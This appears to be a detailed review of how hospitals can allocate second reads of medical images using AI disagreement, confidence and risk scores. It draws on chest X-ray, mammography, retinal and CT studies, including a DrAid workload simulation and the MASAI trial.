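Urgency also limits how long a second read can take. If a patient with a collapsed lung goes home before the second reader sees the X-ray, the correction may come too late, and the effective value of c is close to zero.

The burden of a second read depends on what the reader has to do. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier study's timings of 132 seconds for an arbitration read and 25 seconds for a single read. If a second read in the pneumothorax example carried a burden of five units instead of one, the threshold would rise from 1.8% to 8.5%.

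Medical statisticians use a similar rule in decision curve analysis, a method for judging whether a prediction model is worth acting on. They set a threshold probability, p, above which a doctor would intervene. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, for which p is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The net benefit of using the model on n patients is:

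true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)

At a threshold of 20%, the harm of four unnecessary procedures equals the benefit of one justified procedure. This formula does not separately include the chance that a second reader fails to correct an error or creates a new one, so a hospital that used it without adjustment would overestimate the value of second reads.

Doctors may find it hard to say how many reads a missed pneumothorax is worth. They can instead choose a threshold that seems sensible and calculate the number of reads it implies. With the same c, o and harm of a false alarm, a threshold of 2% implies that a miss is equivalent to about 90 reads. If 90 seems too low, they should lower the threshold.

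### A fixed number of reads per day

Many departments can't add every read that the formula justifies. If a radiologist has time for 20 extra reads a day, the department should rank the images by net benefit and send the top 20 for a second read, leaving out any with a negative net benefit. The threshold is then the score of the twentieth image, which will be higher on a day with many doubtful images.

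The department should first reread the images where a second read is expected to prevent the most harm, even if other images are more likely to be mislabeled. Suppose one X-ray has a 10% chance of a missed nodule, with a harm of 20, and another has a 3% chance of a missed pneumothorax, with a harm of 100. If the second reader corrects 60% of misses, rereading the first X-ray prevents 1.2 units of harm on average and rereading the other prevents 1.8, so the X-ray with the possible pneumothorax should come first. If some reads take much longer than others, the department should rank them by harm prevented per minute.

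Images arrive throughout the day, so the department cannot rank them all before second reads begin. It can instead set a threshold that would have produced about 20 second reads a day in recent weeks, and adjust the threshold if the daily number drifts.

### Plotting errors caught against images re-read

To compare thresholds, a hospital can take past cases that have a reference standard and a second read, sort them by score from highest to lowest, and plot the share of first-decision errors that the second reader corrected against the share of images re-read. If the hospital chose images at random, the plot would be a straight line that ends at c when every image has been re-read. The curve for a useful model rises above that line early and then flattens. A second curve can show the new errors that second reads introduce.

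*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* provides data for a similar plot, with examinations ranked by an AI's cancer score. The top 3% of examinations contained 81.5% of the cancers that Norwegian screening had detected, and the top 10% contained 93%. The top 1% contained 8.1% of interval cancers, which were diagnosed after readers had passed the examination, and the top 10% contained 38%. The interval cancers are the better guide to the value of extra reads, and their curve is much flatter. Second reads of the top 10% would catch at most 38% of them, because a second reader would not recognise every cancer in the selected examinations.

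The choice of threshold should depend on the yield of the last reads added, which can be far below the average yield. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) tested an extra review during routine screening in Aberdeen. Among 10,889 women, the AI recommended recall for 1,345 whom double reading had not recalled. Readers reviewed these cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, one for every 122 reviews. Most reviews took less than 30 seconds. The reviews with a recorded time took at most about 18 hours in total, but two or three people decided each case, so the staff time could have been several times longer.

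De Vries and colleagues also simulated a stricter threshold, which would have reduced the added workload from 6% to 4% but missed one of the 11 cancers. By these rounded figures, the stricter threshold would have required about 900 reviews to find ten cancers, or one per 90, and the looser threshold added 450 reviews to find one more. A single cancer is too few for a reliable estimate, but a hospital deciding between these thresholds should compare that one cancer with the 450 added reviews rather than use the overall average of 122 reviews per cancer.

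A hospital cannot choose a threshold from the AUC. The AUC would be the same whether the hospital re-read 1% of images or 50%, and it does not reflect how common errors are, how much harm they do or how many readers are on duty. Two models with the same AUC can also perform differently at the threshold a hospital has enough readers to use.

A high AUC is little guide to workload. Kelly and colleagues ran a mammography AI in the background at two screening services, where its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as in their retrospective study. But at the threshold they had chosen using older data, the AI recommended recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks, and the AI's recall rates for the remaining weeks were 6.7% and 10%.

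The model with the higher AUC may not be the better one. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The one with the higher AUC was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor who acted on its probabilities at a fixed threshold could make worse decisions. Claims about saved workload also need caution. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists reductions of 38% to 63% from different studies but does not average them, because the saving depends on the chosen triage threshold.

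### Errors that the AI and the reader share

In the invented example with 1,000 predictions, the reader made about 20 errors, and the AI shared nine of them. Even a perfect disagreement model would miss those nine, because the reader and the AI agreed on them. An imperfect model would flag some of them, but only as false positives.

In the London data, a large proportion of all missed cancers were missed by both the first reader and the AI. Warren and colleagues counted 723 cancers over 39 months. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had recalled 65.4% of the women with these cancers, and neither had recalled the other 34.6%, about 250 women.

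| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Passed by both the first reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| At the screen | 352 | 0.9% |
| Between screening rounds | 136 | 67.6% |
| At the next round | 235 | 66.0% |

The figure in the first row is low partly by definition, because a cancer counts as detected at screening only if the original readers found it. Kelly and colleagues found a similar overlap at five screening services, where the AI missed 75% of 336 interval cancers that human double reading had also missed.

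Many of these cancers were probably not visible at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 interval cancers and found visible signs in 31%. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* classed only 12.9% of interval cancers in a British group as missed. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers after screening with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. It judged 17% to be clear misses and found minimal but significant signs in another 22%.

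A hospital can look for errors shared by the reader and the AI by giving a random sample of the cases on which they agreed to another reader, who sees neither answer. Random selection matters because a model may assign a low risk of disagreement to the cases that both the AI and the reader got wrong. If the hospital audits one agreed case in 20, each error it finds represents about 20 among all agreed cases. If 300 audit reads reveal no errors, the rate of errors that such a reader can detect is probably below 1%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

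For rare diseases, audit reads are much better at measuring shared errors than at correcting them. In the London study, the first reader and the AI both passed about 39,800 women, of whom 250 had cancer. If a fifth of those cancers were visible, there would be one visible cancer for every 800 women. A second reader who recognised 40% of them and overturned 2% of decisions would find one cancer and raise about 40 false alarms per 2,000 audit reads. The reviews in Aberdeen needed 122 reads per cancer. Audits would find more errors per read for common findings that readers often miss.

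The hospital can find more errors per audit read by sampling riskier cases more often. For example, it might audit one in five of the agreed cases that a prediction quality model scores as most likely to be wrong, and one in 50 of the others. Each error in the first group would count as five and each in the second as 50, which keeps the estimate of the overall error rate unbiased.

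## A chest X-ray pipeline built on predicted disagreement

Sanchez and colleagues designed their reporting software for chest X-rays around a model that predicts disagreement, but no radiologist used the software in the study. The researchers estimated its effect on workload by simulating its use on one hospital's past records.

### The records from Nam Dinh Hospital

Radiologists at Nam Dinh Hospital in Vietnam read these X-rays with DrAid between October 2019 and February 2022. DrAid lists the findings it detects and marks their locations. The radiologist can add them to the report, search for others or ask for a second opinion. The researchers took a random sample of 10,569 patients and removed 794 without radiologist labels, leaving 9,775. They compared DrAid's labels with the final report across 20 findings, including "no finding". They ignored location, so nodules that DrAid and the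 radiologist marked in different places counted as agreement.

The abstract gives an average disagreement rate of 6.5%, but the paper's table of findings gives 5.34%. The table's average prevalence is 6.54%, so the abstract may quote the wrong column. But the median and quartiles that the text reports with the 6.5% match neither column, so that figure could also come from an earlier version of the analysis. The 5.34% is safer to use because anyone can recalculate it from the rates in the table.

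Both figures are rates per finding. With 20 findings on each X-ray, a rate of 5.34% means an average of 1.07 disagreements per X-ray. The table's prevalences and error rates also show what kind of disagreements these were:

| Per 100 X-rays | In the radiologist's report | Not in the report |
|---|---|---|
| DrAid: present | 100 | 76 |
| DrAid: absent | 31 | 1,793 |

Radiologists left out 43% of the findings that DrAid marked as present. The overall disagreement rate is low because most findings are absent from most X-rays, and DrAid and the radiologist usually agree about that.

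The disagreement rate also varies widely by finding, from 26.6% for "no finding" to 0.08% for edema, with lung scars at 15.35% and pneumothorax at 1.2%. Some cases count twice, because if DrAid marks a scar on an X-ray that the radiologist considers normal, that counts as a disagreement about both the scar and "no finding".

### One patient in four categories

The design has four components, and each gives one of two answers about a finding. Three are the diagnostic model, the disagreement model and a prediction quality model, which rates the AI's label as trustworthy or not. The fourth is a list, drawn up with experts, that gives each finding high or low clinical significance. Together they can give 16 combinations of answers. The researchers discussed what the software should do in each case and reduced the display to four categories:

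| Category | Findings in it | What the radiologist does |
|---|---|---|
| Review Required | High significance, predicted disagreement | Must answer yes or no before submitting the report |
| Quick Access | Low significance, predicted disagreement | Looks, and adds the finding if it is there |
| Automatic Inclusion | AI says present, predicted agreement | Removes the finding if it is wrong |
| Searchable | AI says absent, predicted agreement | Searches for the finding by name to add it |

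In the invented car accident case, the pneumothorax that the AI missed appears under Review Required, and the radiologist confirms it is present. "Medical device" appears under Quick Access, but the radiologist doesn't add it because the AI has mistaken a small artefact for a pacemaker. A rib fracture is already in the report under Automatic Inclusion, and the radiologist checks it and leaves it in. The remaining findings are under Searchable and aren't listed for the radiologist. Sanchez and colleagues expect the whole process to take 30 to 60 seconds.

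A finding can appear under Review Required whether the AI has labeled it present or absent. The researchers designed it this way partly to avoid biasing the radiologist with the AI's answer. But DrAid marks the location of each finding it detects, so if the software showed those marks, the radiologist would know the answer anyway.

The simulation used a fixed list of significant findings. In practice, a finding's significance depends on why the doctor ordered the X-ray. A medical device is usually a minor finding, but it is significant if the doctor ordered the X-ray to check the device's position.

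### The rule for a second read

Predicted disagreement affects only the display. The software requests a second read only after the radiologist rejects an AI label for a highly significant finding, and only if the prediction quality model rated that label as reliable.

In the accident case, the radiologist contradicted the AI about a pneumothorax, which is a significant finding. If the prediction quality model rated the AI's "absent" label as reliable, another clinician would check whether the patient has a pneumothorax. Otherwise, the radiologist's decision would stand. The radiologist also contradicted the AI about the medical device, but that finding has low significance, so it gets no second read. The same rule applies in every category, so a radiologist who searched for and added a significant finding that nobody expected to be contentious could also trigger a second read.

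The rule therefore targets the radiologist's errors. A radiologist who rejects a label may be mistaken if the label is probably right, but has probably corrected the AI if the label is doubtful. The rule can't catch a wrong label that the radiologist accepts, even if the disagreement model flagged it.

The second reader answers a question about one finding without seeing either earlier answer. Sanchez and colleagues expect this also to prevent alert fatigue (the tendency to ignore warnings after too many false ones), because some of the patients will have the finding and others won't. But a second reader who knew the rule for selecting cases could often guess the first reader's answer, because in over 90% of the pneumothorax disagreements at Nam Dinh, DrAid had marked a pneumothorax and the radiologist had not.

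The paper doesn't specify who makes the final decision when the second reader contradicts the first. If the AI and the first reader disagree on a yes/no question, the second reader must side with one of them. A hospital would have to choose between accepting that majority and sending the case to arbitration.

### How the simulation counts work

The simulation compares the design with a simpler interface, which lists every finding the AI marks as present under Quick Access and leaves the rest under Searchable. A click on "yes", "no", "add" or "remove" has a weight of 1 unit, and a search has a weight of 4. Considering a finding on the image counts as 4 units under Review Required, 3.5 under Quick Access, 1.5 under Automatic Inclusion and 1 under Searchable. The researchers chose the weights so that the simpler interface would total about 30 units per X-ray, which they expected to correspond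 to about 30 seconds.

For a finding of high significance, these weights add up as follows:

| AI's label and radiologist's decision | Simpler interface | New design, flagged | New design, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI present, radiologist keeps it | 4.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| AI present, radiologist rejects it | 3.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| AI absent, radiologist adds it | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AI absent, radiologist agrees | 1 | 5 | 1 |

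The design saves the radiologist the most work when the AI correctly predicts both the finding and the radiologist's agreement, because the finding goes into the report without a click and the radiologist spends less time on it. It adds the most work when the disagreement model wrongly flags a finding that everyone agrees is absent.

The simulation used real DrAid labels and real reports, but the researchers had no disagreement model or prediction quality model, so they used random draws in place of both. At the default settings, each real disagreement had an 80% chance of being flagged, and each agreement had a 3% chance. Each disagreement on a significant finding had a 5% chance of getting a second read. They then changed one setting at a time and repeated each simulation ten times on resampled patients.

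| Setting | Workload compared with the simpler interface |
|---|---|
| Defaults: true positive rate 80%, false positive rate 3%, 5% of eligible disagreements re-read | −4.8% |
| False positive rate 1% | −9.55% |
| False positive rate 10% | +12.04% |
| True positive rate 30% | −7.8% |
| True positive rate 95% | −3.5% |
| All eligible disagreements re-read | +6.67% |

The false positive rate matters most because agreements far outnumber disagreements. Each extra percentage point adds about 2.4% to the workload, so the saving disappears at a false positive rate of about 5%.

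The average also hides differences between findings. For pneumothorax, the default settings would produce about 293 false flags per 10,000 X-rays on patients whom both DrAid and the radiologist considered clear. At four extra units of work each, these flags would add about 1,170 units. Automatic Inclusion would save three units on each of about 125 accepted labels, or 375 in total. With smaller items included, pneumothorax would take about 8% more work than in the simpler interface, even without second reads. When the researchers grouped the findings, the design did better on common findings than on rare ones. But the common findings also had more disagreements and more false alarms from DrAid, so the researchers could not separate these effects. They advise other hospitals to repeat the analysis on their own data before adopting the design.

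### The second reader's time

The simulation appears to count some of the second reader's time, because workload rises with the share of disagreements that get a second read. But the published table of weights has no entry for a second read. The results imply that each second read adds about three units of workload if every disagreement concerned a significant finding, and about ten if only a third did. On the paper's scale, that is three to ten seconds.

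This might be enough for a glance at the image, but a second reader also has to stop other work and open the case. If each second read took 30 seconds, re-reading just 5% of the eligible disagreements could cancel as much as the whole 4.8% saving. The paper also combines both clinicians' effort in one total, but a hospital short of senior radiologists would want to know how much of their time the second reads would take.

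The 5% is also an assumption, because no prediction quality model existed to measure it. It represents the share of eligible disagreements in which such a model would rate the AI's prediction as reliable. If the share were above about 45%, the design would add work. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their second reads were almost random, except that they were restricted to significant findings.

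### What the 4.8% saving depends on

Missed disagreements add little work in the simulation. If the disagreement model fails to flag a label that the radiologist would reject, the finding goes straight into the report, and the simulation assumes the radiologist always notices and removes it. This takes 2.5 units of work, half as much as answering the question under Review Required. A worse disagreement model therefore appears to save more work. If the reported trends continue in a straight line, as the calculation method implies, a model that never flagged anything would cut workload by about 17%.

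Such a model would also put every finding that DrAid marked into the report. Even at the default settings, the software would automatically include about 15 findings per 100 X-rays that the radiologist would reject, or one in seven of those it included. At a true positive rate of 30%, it would include about 53 such findings per 100 X-rays, or one in three. Sanchez and colleagues describe disagreements about automatically included findings as very rare, which is true as a share of all 20 findings on every X-ray but not as a share of the findings the software writes into reports.

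Radiologists might also fail to remove some of these findings. The researchers designed the software partly to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it, but Automatic Inclusion could make it worse. The simulation could not detect this, because it treated the radiologist's past decisions as fixed. It also had no reference standard, so it could not measure how many errors the design would prevent or cause.

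Much of the saving comes from the assumption that radiologists would spend 1.5 units considering an automatically included finding, compared with 3.5 in the simpler interface. The software would automatically include about 1.1 findings per X-ray. If radiologists checked these as carefully as before, the extra two units for each would turn the 4.8% saving into an increase of nearly 3%. Sanchez and colleagues say that their weights are suggestions to users and aren't based on measured times. The confidence intervals are narrow, at about 0.2 percentage points for the main result, but they reflect only the random draws and the choice of patients, not uncertainty about the weights.

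The default disagreement model is also better than those reported so far. If its scores for agreements and disagreements followed two bell curves of equal width, its true positive rate of 80% at a false positive rate of 3% would require an AUC of about 0.97. Chen and colleagues' chest X-ray error predictor averaged 0.881, and the best model of doctors' disagreement about retinal photographs reached 0.781. Sharma and colleagues, who trained a disagreement model on chest X-rays for CheXthought, did not report an AUC. These models predict different things, so the comparison is rough.

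A disagreement model with an AUC of 0.881 and the same bell curves would miss about 58% of disagreements at a false positive rate of 3%. In the simulation, its saving would be about 7%, more than the default model's. To flag 80% of disagreements, it would need a false positive rate of about 20%, and workload would rise by more than a third.

A trained model's mistakes would also not be random. It might miss most disagreements about subtle pneumothoraces, flag nearly all those about lung scars, and still have an average true positive rate of 80%. The researchers suggest training a real disagreement model and testing it at several thresholds to show how its true and false positive rates change together.

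The researchers released their code and a dataset, *RadAI*, which contains DrAid's labels and the radiologists' decisions, so others can check much of this. A hospital could replace the weights with its own timings and run the simulation again. But the dataset is a table without the X-rays, so nobody could use it to train a disagreement model that examines images.

### DrAid's disagreements checked against CT

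A later study of DrAid provides some of the missing evidence, although it did not test the design. Bùi, Lâm and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence in chest radiograph interpretation*, used 637 chest X-rays from a military hospital in Hanoi, each with a matching CT scan. Six radiologists read the X-rays without AI and then, a month later, with DrAid. The reference standard was based on the CT scans, and another radiologist checked whether each abnormality was visible on the X-ray.

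The radiologists disagreed with DrAid 416 times across six findings before they saw its output. DrAid was right in 250 of these disagreements (60.1%). It was right in 16 of the 22 about pneumothorax but only 24 of the 59 about fractures. The Nam Dinh analysis would have counted all 250 as DrAid's errors.

The percentages in the paper correspond to 28 pneumothoraces, of which DrAid found 22. The radiologists found eight on their own and 15 with DrAid's help, so they must have rejected DrAid's label in at least seven patients who had a pneumothorax. The second-read rule is meant to catch these cases, provided that the prediction quality model rates DrAid's label as likely to be correct. Choosing 5% of these cases at random, as the simulation did, would catch fewer than one on average.

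A good prediction quality model would probably trigger many more second reads than the simulation assumed. If it rated DrAid's output as reliable exactly when DrAid was right, about 60% of disagreements like those in the Hanoi study would qualify for a second read, provided they concerned significant findings. At that share, the Nam Dinh simulation implies that workload would rise by 2% instead of falling by 4.8%. The extra work might be worthwhile if the second reads caught missed pneumothoraces.

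Bùi and colleagues also found that the radiologists took an average of 79.9 seconds per X-ray without AI and 62.8 seconds with it. The time with AI is about twice the 30 seconds that Sanchez and colleagues assumed. Familiarity may explain some of the 17-second improvement, because the radiologists always read without AI first.

The results may not apply to most chest X-rays. The researchers used a convenience sample of patients who had all also had CT scans, so the patients were probably sicker or harder to diagnose than usual. The sample also contained only 28 pneumothoraces.

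### Work since 2023

Sanchez and colleagues announced a separate study that would have people use the software, to check the workload estimates and measure the effect of the safety features. It appears to be unpublished as of October 2026, and no other team appears to have tested the design with readers.

Such a study would have to be large to confirm the saving. A 4.8% reduction in the 62.8 seconds that Bùi and colleagues measured is three seconds, and individual reading times had a standard deviation of 34 seconds. A simple comparison would need about 2,000 readings with each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer might be enough if the same radiologists read similar cases with both interfaces.

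Sanchez and colleagues did not build a prediction quality model because they lacked several reads of the same image, which they needed to tell a faulty AI prediction from a controversial diagnosis. Three of them have since helped to produce a dataset that could fill this gap. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) contains assessments of 324 chest X-ray cases by 227 radiologists, with and without AI predictions. The reads without AI could provide independent disagreement labels, although 324 cases are few for training a model that examines images.

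*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If radiologists using the new design did the same, some of their disagreements with the AI would be mistakes, and the second-read rule would matter more than the order of findings on the screen.

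Pranav Rajpurkar, the senior author of the 2023 paper, has since argued for a clearer division of work between AI and radiologists, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). In a keynote summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, he proposed that AI should read the cases it is confident about and clinicians the rest, with AI assistance shown only when the clinician is unsure. In the 2023 design, a radiologist reads every X-ray and can remove anything the AI has added to the report. The later proposal could save far more than 4.8% of the radiologists' work, but radiologists would not review the cases that the AI read alone, so they could not disagree with it on those cases.

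## Allocating reads in screening programmes: what studies and trials found

No screening programme appears to allocate reads by predicted disagreement. In the large studies, an image gets a second reader when the AI and the first reader have already disagreed about it, when the AI is uncertain, or when the AI gives it a high risk score. A hospital can use any of these signals without training a disagreement model, so such a model is worth building only if it allocates reads better than they do.

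In Norwegian screening data, only one of the two radiologists had marked the mammogram as suspicious in 23% of the cancers found at screening (Larsen and colleagues, 2022, *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*). A programme that dropped one reader at random from every examination would miss about half of these cancers, or roughly one in nine of all the cancers it now finds. A policy that cuts second reads therefore has to keep them for as many of these women as it can.

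### AI as one of two readers

The simplest way to use observed disagreement is to replace the second reader with an AI. The AI and the radiologist decide separately, and arbitration settles the cases on which they differ. Human reads per examination then average 1 plus the share of examinations on which the AI and the radiologist disagree. With two human readers, the average is 2 plus the share on which those two readers disagree.

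Sharma and colleagues simulated this arrangement on their 275,900 mammography examinations by pairing an AI with the original first reader. Arbitration rose from 3.3% of examinations to 12.3%. If an arbitration takes as long as an ordinary read, human reads fall by 44.8%, from 2.033 to 1.123 per examination. If it takes four times as long, the workload falls by 30.0%, from the equivalent of 2.132 reads to 1.492. The paper reports these two savings as its range. By the same calculation, the saving would be 24% with the timings that Kelly and colleagues used, in which an arbitration takes just over five times as long as an ordinary read. There would be no saving if each arbitration took as much staff time as 11 ordinary reads, which could happen with a panel of three.

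The AI's false alarms probably explain most of the extra arbitration. At the British centres, the AI flagged 10–11% of the women without cancer for recall, compared with 3–5% for the first readers. In Hungary, the AI raised slightly fewer false alarms than the first readers, and more of the saving remained when arbitration was slow (38%, compared with 24–31% at the British centres).

In the British data, the recall rate stayed at 3.8%, but cancer detection fell from 8.8 to 8.6 per 1,000 examinations, or about 40 fewer cancers in 192,490 examinations. In Hungary, recalls fell from 9.2% to 7.8% and detection from 7.7 to 7.6 per 1,000. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a relative fall of up to 10%. Kheiron, which developed the AI, took part in the study, and an outside research organisation carried out the main statistical analysis.

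The simulation may understate what the AI would add. The AI marked 177 examinations of women whose cancer was found at the next screening round, but the simulated programme recalled only 37 of these women. As with the interval cancers, this is partly because the simulation reused the original readers' decisions, and an arbitrator who knew the AI had marked something might have looked more closely. But the real arbitrators in the London study also dismissed most such recalls.

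A disagreement model would add little to this arrangement, because a radiologist reads every mammogram anyway. If the model flagged 80% of disagreements and 3% of agreements, as Sanchez and colleagues assumed, it would flag about 12.5% of these examinations. Arbitrating every observed disagreement would take about as many extra reads, whereas the model would miss a fifth of the disagreements.

### Retinal photographs

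Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, compared the same two arrangements on 6,904 retinal photographs from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists had labelled every photograph without seeing the AI's output or one another's labels, and the researchers reconstructed each arrangement from these labels. When the AI and one specialist disagreed, another specialist's original label settled the case, so the final answer was a majority vote of the AI and two specialists.

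The photographs covered age-related macular degeneration (AMD, damage to the centre of the retina), diabetic retinopathy and retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein in the retina). The ranges in the table come from different choices of specialists:

| | AMD | Diabetic retinopathy | Retinal vein occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists disagree | 5.7–10.3% | 0.9–1.7% | 0.2–0.3% |
| AI and a specialist disagree | 6.8–11.2% | 1.8–2.3% | 7.3% |
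| Human reads per image, two specialists | 2.06–2.10 | 2.01–2.02 | 2.00 |
| Human reads per image, AI and one specialist | 1.07–1.11 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Sensitivity, two specialists | 84.5% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Sensitivity, AI and one specialist | 84.2–95.0% | 95.9–96.8% | 98.5–99.4% |
| Specificity, two specialists | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Specificity, AI and one specialist | 97.8–99.7% | 99.9–100.0% | 100.0% |

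Human reads fell by 46–49% for all three diseases. Arbitration added only 0.07 reads per image even for vein occlusion, where the AI disagreed with specialists more than 20 times as often as specialists disagreed with one another. Nearly all of those disagreements were false alarms by the AI, and about 500 arbitration reads removed at least 490 of the 492 false alarms. The arrangement also found one to four more cases than two specialists did.

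Arbitration was much worse at correcting the AI's misses. If the AI marks a diseased eye as healthy, the majority vote is right only if both specialists mark the disease. The AI missed AMD in 67 photographs, and the specialists corrected between 2 and 20 of these misses. For diabetic retinopathy, they corrected 17 to 20 of 37.

For AMD, the result also depended on which specialists took part. One marked AMD on 17.4% of the photographs, another on 12.5% and the third on 7.8%, although 14.2% had it according to the reference standard. The AI improved sensitivity only in combinations that included the specialist who marked AMD most often. Without that specialist, the other two outvoted many of the AI's correct findings. The best combination found about 100 more of the 949 photographs with AMD than the three specialists did together, but it also raised about 125 false alarms, while the specialists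 raised almost none.

The AI's threshold had a similar effect for AMD. The researchers compared settings aimed at 95% and 99.5% sensitivity. In one combination, the 99.5% target raised the arrangement's sensitivity from 85.4% to 94.0% and lowered its specificity from 99.2% to 96.7%. Across combinations, human reads rose from 1.04–1.07 to 1.10–1.17 per image. A service can therefore find more disease with a few extra reads per 100 images, provided that its arbitrators don't overrule the additional findings.

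The reference standard favoured the human readers. If all three specialists gave the same label at first, that label became the reference, so a lesion that all three missed but the AI marked counted as a false alarm. The researchers also excluded photographs that a senior ophthalmologist could not classify, which are probably among the images readers disagree on most. VUNO, which makes the AI, employed some of the authors. The study counted reads, not minutes, so it does not show how much time a clinic would save.

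### Alerts for urgent CT scans

A hospital can also leave its ordinary reading unchanged and use disagreement between the radiologist and the AI to catch mistakes after the report is written. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) describes a system that requests a manual review of an urgent CT scan when the AI has found something, the radiologist's report is negative, and nobody has opened the AI's output. Of more than 111,000 scans, 46 met all three conditions, and reviewers confirmed that the radiologist had missed a diagnosis in 26 of those.

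More than half of the alerts were therefore correct, whereas the extra reviews in Aberdeen found one cancer per 122 reads, and the review of mismatched chest X-ray reports found one relevant miss per 113. Much of the difference is probably due to the condition that nobody has opened the AI's output. This excludes scans on which the radiologist considered the AI's finding and rejected it, so the remaining disagreements are mostly oversights.

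This precision comes with narrow coverage. The system made one request for every 2,400 scans and found one miss for every 4,300. It gives no alert when a radiologist looks at a correct AI finding and dismisses it, or when the AI and the radiologist miss the same thing. The reported results do not include a re-read of a sample of the remaining scans, so the share of all missed diagnoses that the 26 represent is unknown.

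### AI confidence

Both of these methods need a radiologist's decision before they can select a case. An AI's own uncertainty is available before anyone reads the image. Verboom and colleagues used it in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, published in *Radiology* in 2025. As RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* explains, their AI gives each examination a probability of malignancy and an estimate of how uncertain that probability is. One threshold applies to the probability and the other to the uncertainty:

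| | Probability below the recall threshold | Probability above the recall threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI is certain | Normal result, no radiologist | Recall, no radiologist |
| AI is uncertain | Two radiologists read | Two radiologists read |

The researchers tried several measures of uncertainty and built the rule on the entropy of the mean probability of malignancy in the most suspicious region. For a yes/no outcome with probability p, entropy in bits is:

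−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when p is 50%. It is 0.14 when p is 2% and 0.19 when p is 97%, so low entropy can mean a confident score for either a harmless region or cancer. Verboom told RSNA that a single probability is often a poor guide to certainty because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Averaging several scores can help. Scores of 5% and 95% for the same region each look confident, but their mean is 50%, which has an entropy of 1.

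The researchers used 41,469 screening examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. They divided the women into two equal groups, chose the thresholds on one group and tested them on the other. Radiologists would still have read 61.9% of the examinations, or about 1.24 reads per examination before any arbitration, instead of two. The simulated recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 examinations, compared with 23.9 for double reading, and the detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The difference in detection amounts to roughly two cancers in a test group of about 20,700 examinations.

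The AI performed much better when its predictions were certain (AUC 0.96) than when they were uncertain (0.87). Cancer was about as common in the certain examinations (9.8 per 1,000) as in the uncertain ones (8.6 per 1,000). In the certain group, the AI found 85.4% of the cancers, compared with 88.9% for double reading. The AI would therefore have missed about 11 of the 77 cancers in that group, and no radiologist would have looked at those mammograms.

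AI alone would also have made 19% of the recalls. Verboom noted that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggested that radiologists could review the AI's recalls as well. This would add little work, since these recalls amount to fewer than five per 1,000 examinations. Double reading all of them would reduce the saving in reads from 38.1% to about 37.6%. Having a radiologist read every mammogram would reduce the saving far more, because most of it comes from the examinations that the AI clears.

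The AI's predictions were more often uncertain for younger women with dense breasts, so this rule would give them more of the radiologists' time. Like CoDoC's results, these come from past examinations, and Verboom called for further research, ideally a prospective trial.

### AI risk scores and the MASAI trial

A risk score ranks examinations by the AI's estimate of how likely cancer is, regardless of how certain that estimate is. The strongest evidence for allocating reads this way comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read the examinations with low risk scores and two read those with high scores. Earlier results from the trial showed 44% fewer screen readings in the AI group than in the standard group.

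*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the standard one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the researchers had to rule out a ratio above 1.20, or about 2.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women instead of 1.76. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, just below that limit. By a rough calculation, two or three more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised it above 1.20.

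The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, and The ASCO Post gives a confidence interval of 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 compared with 48), but the researchers present these counts as descriptive.

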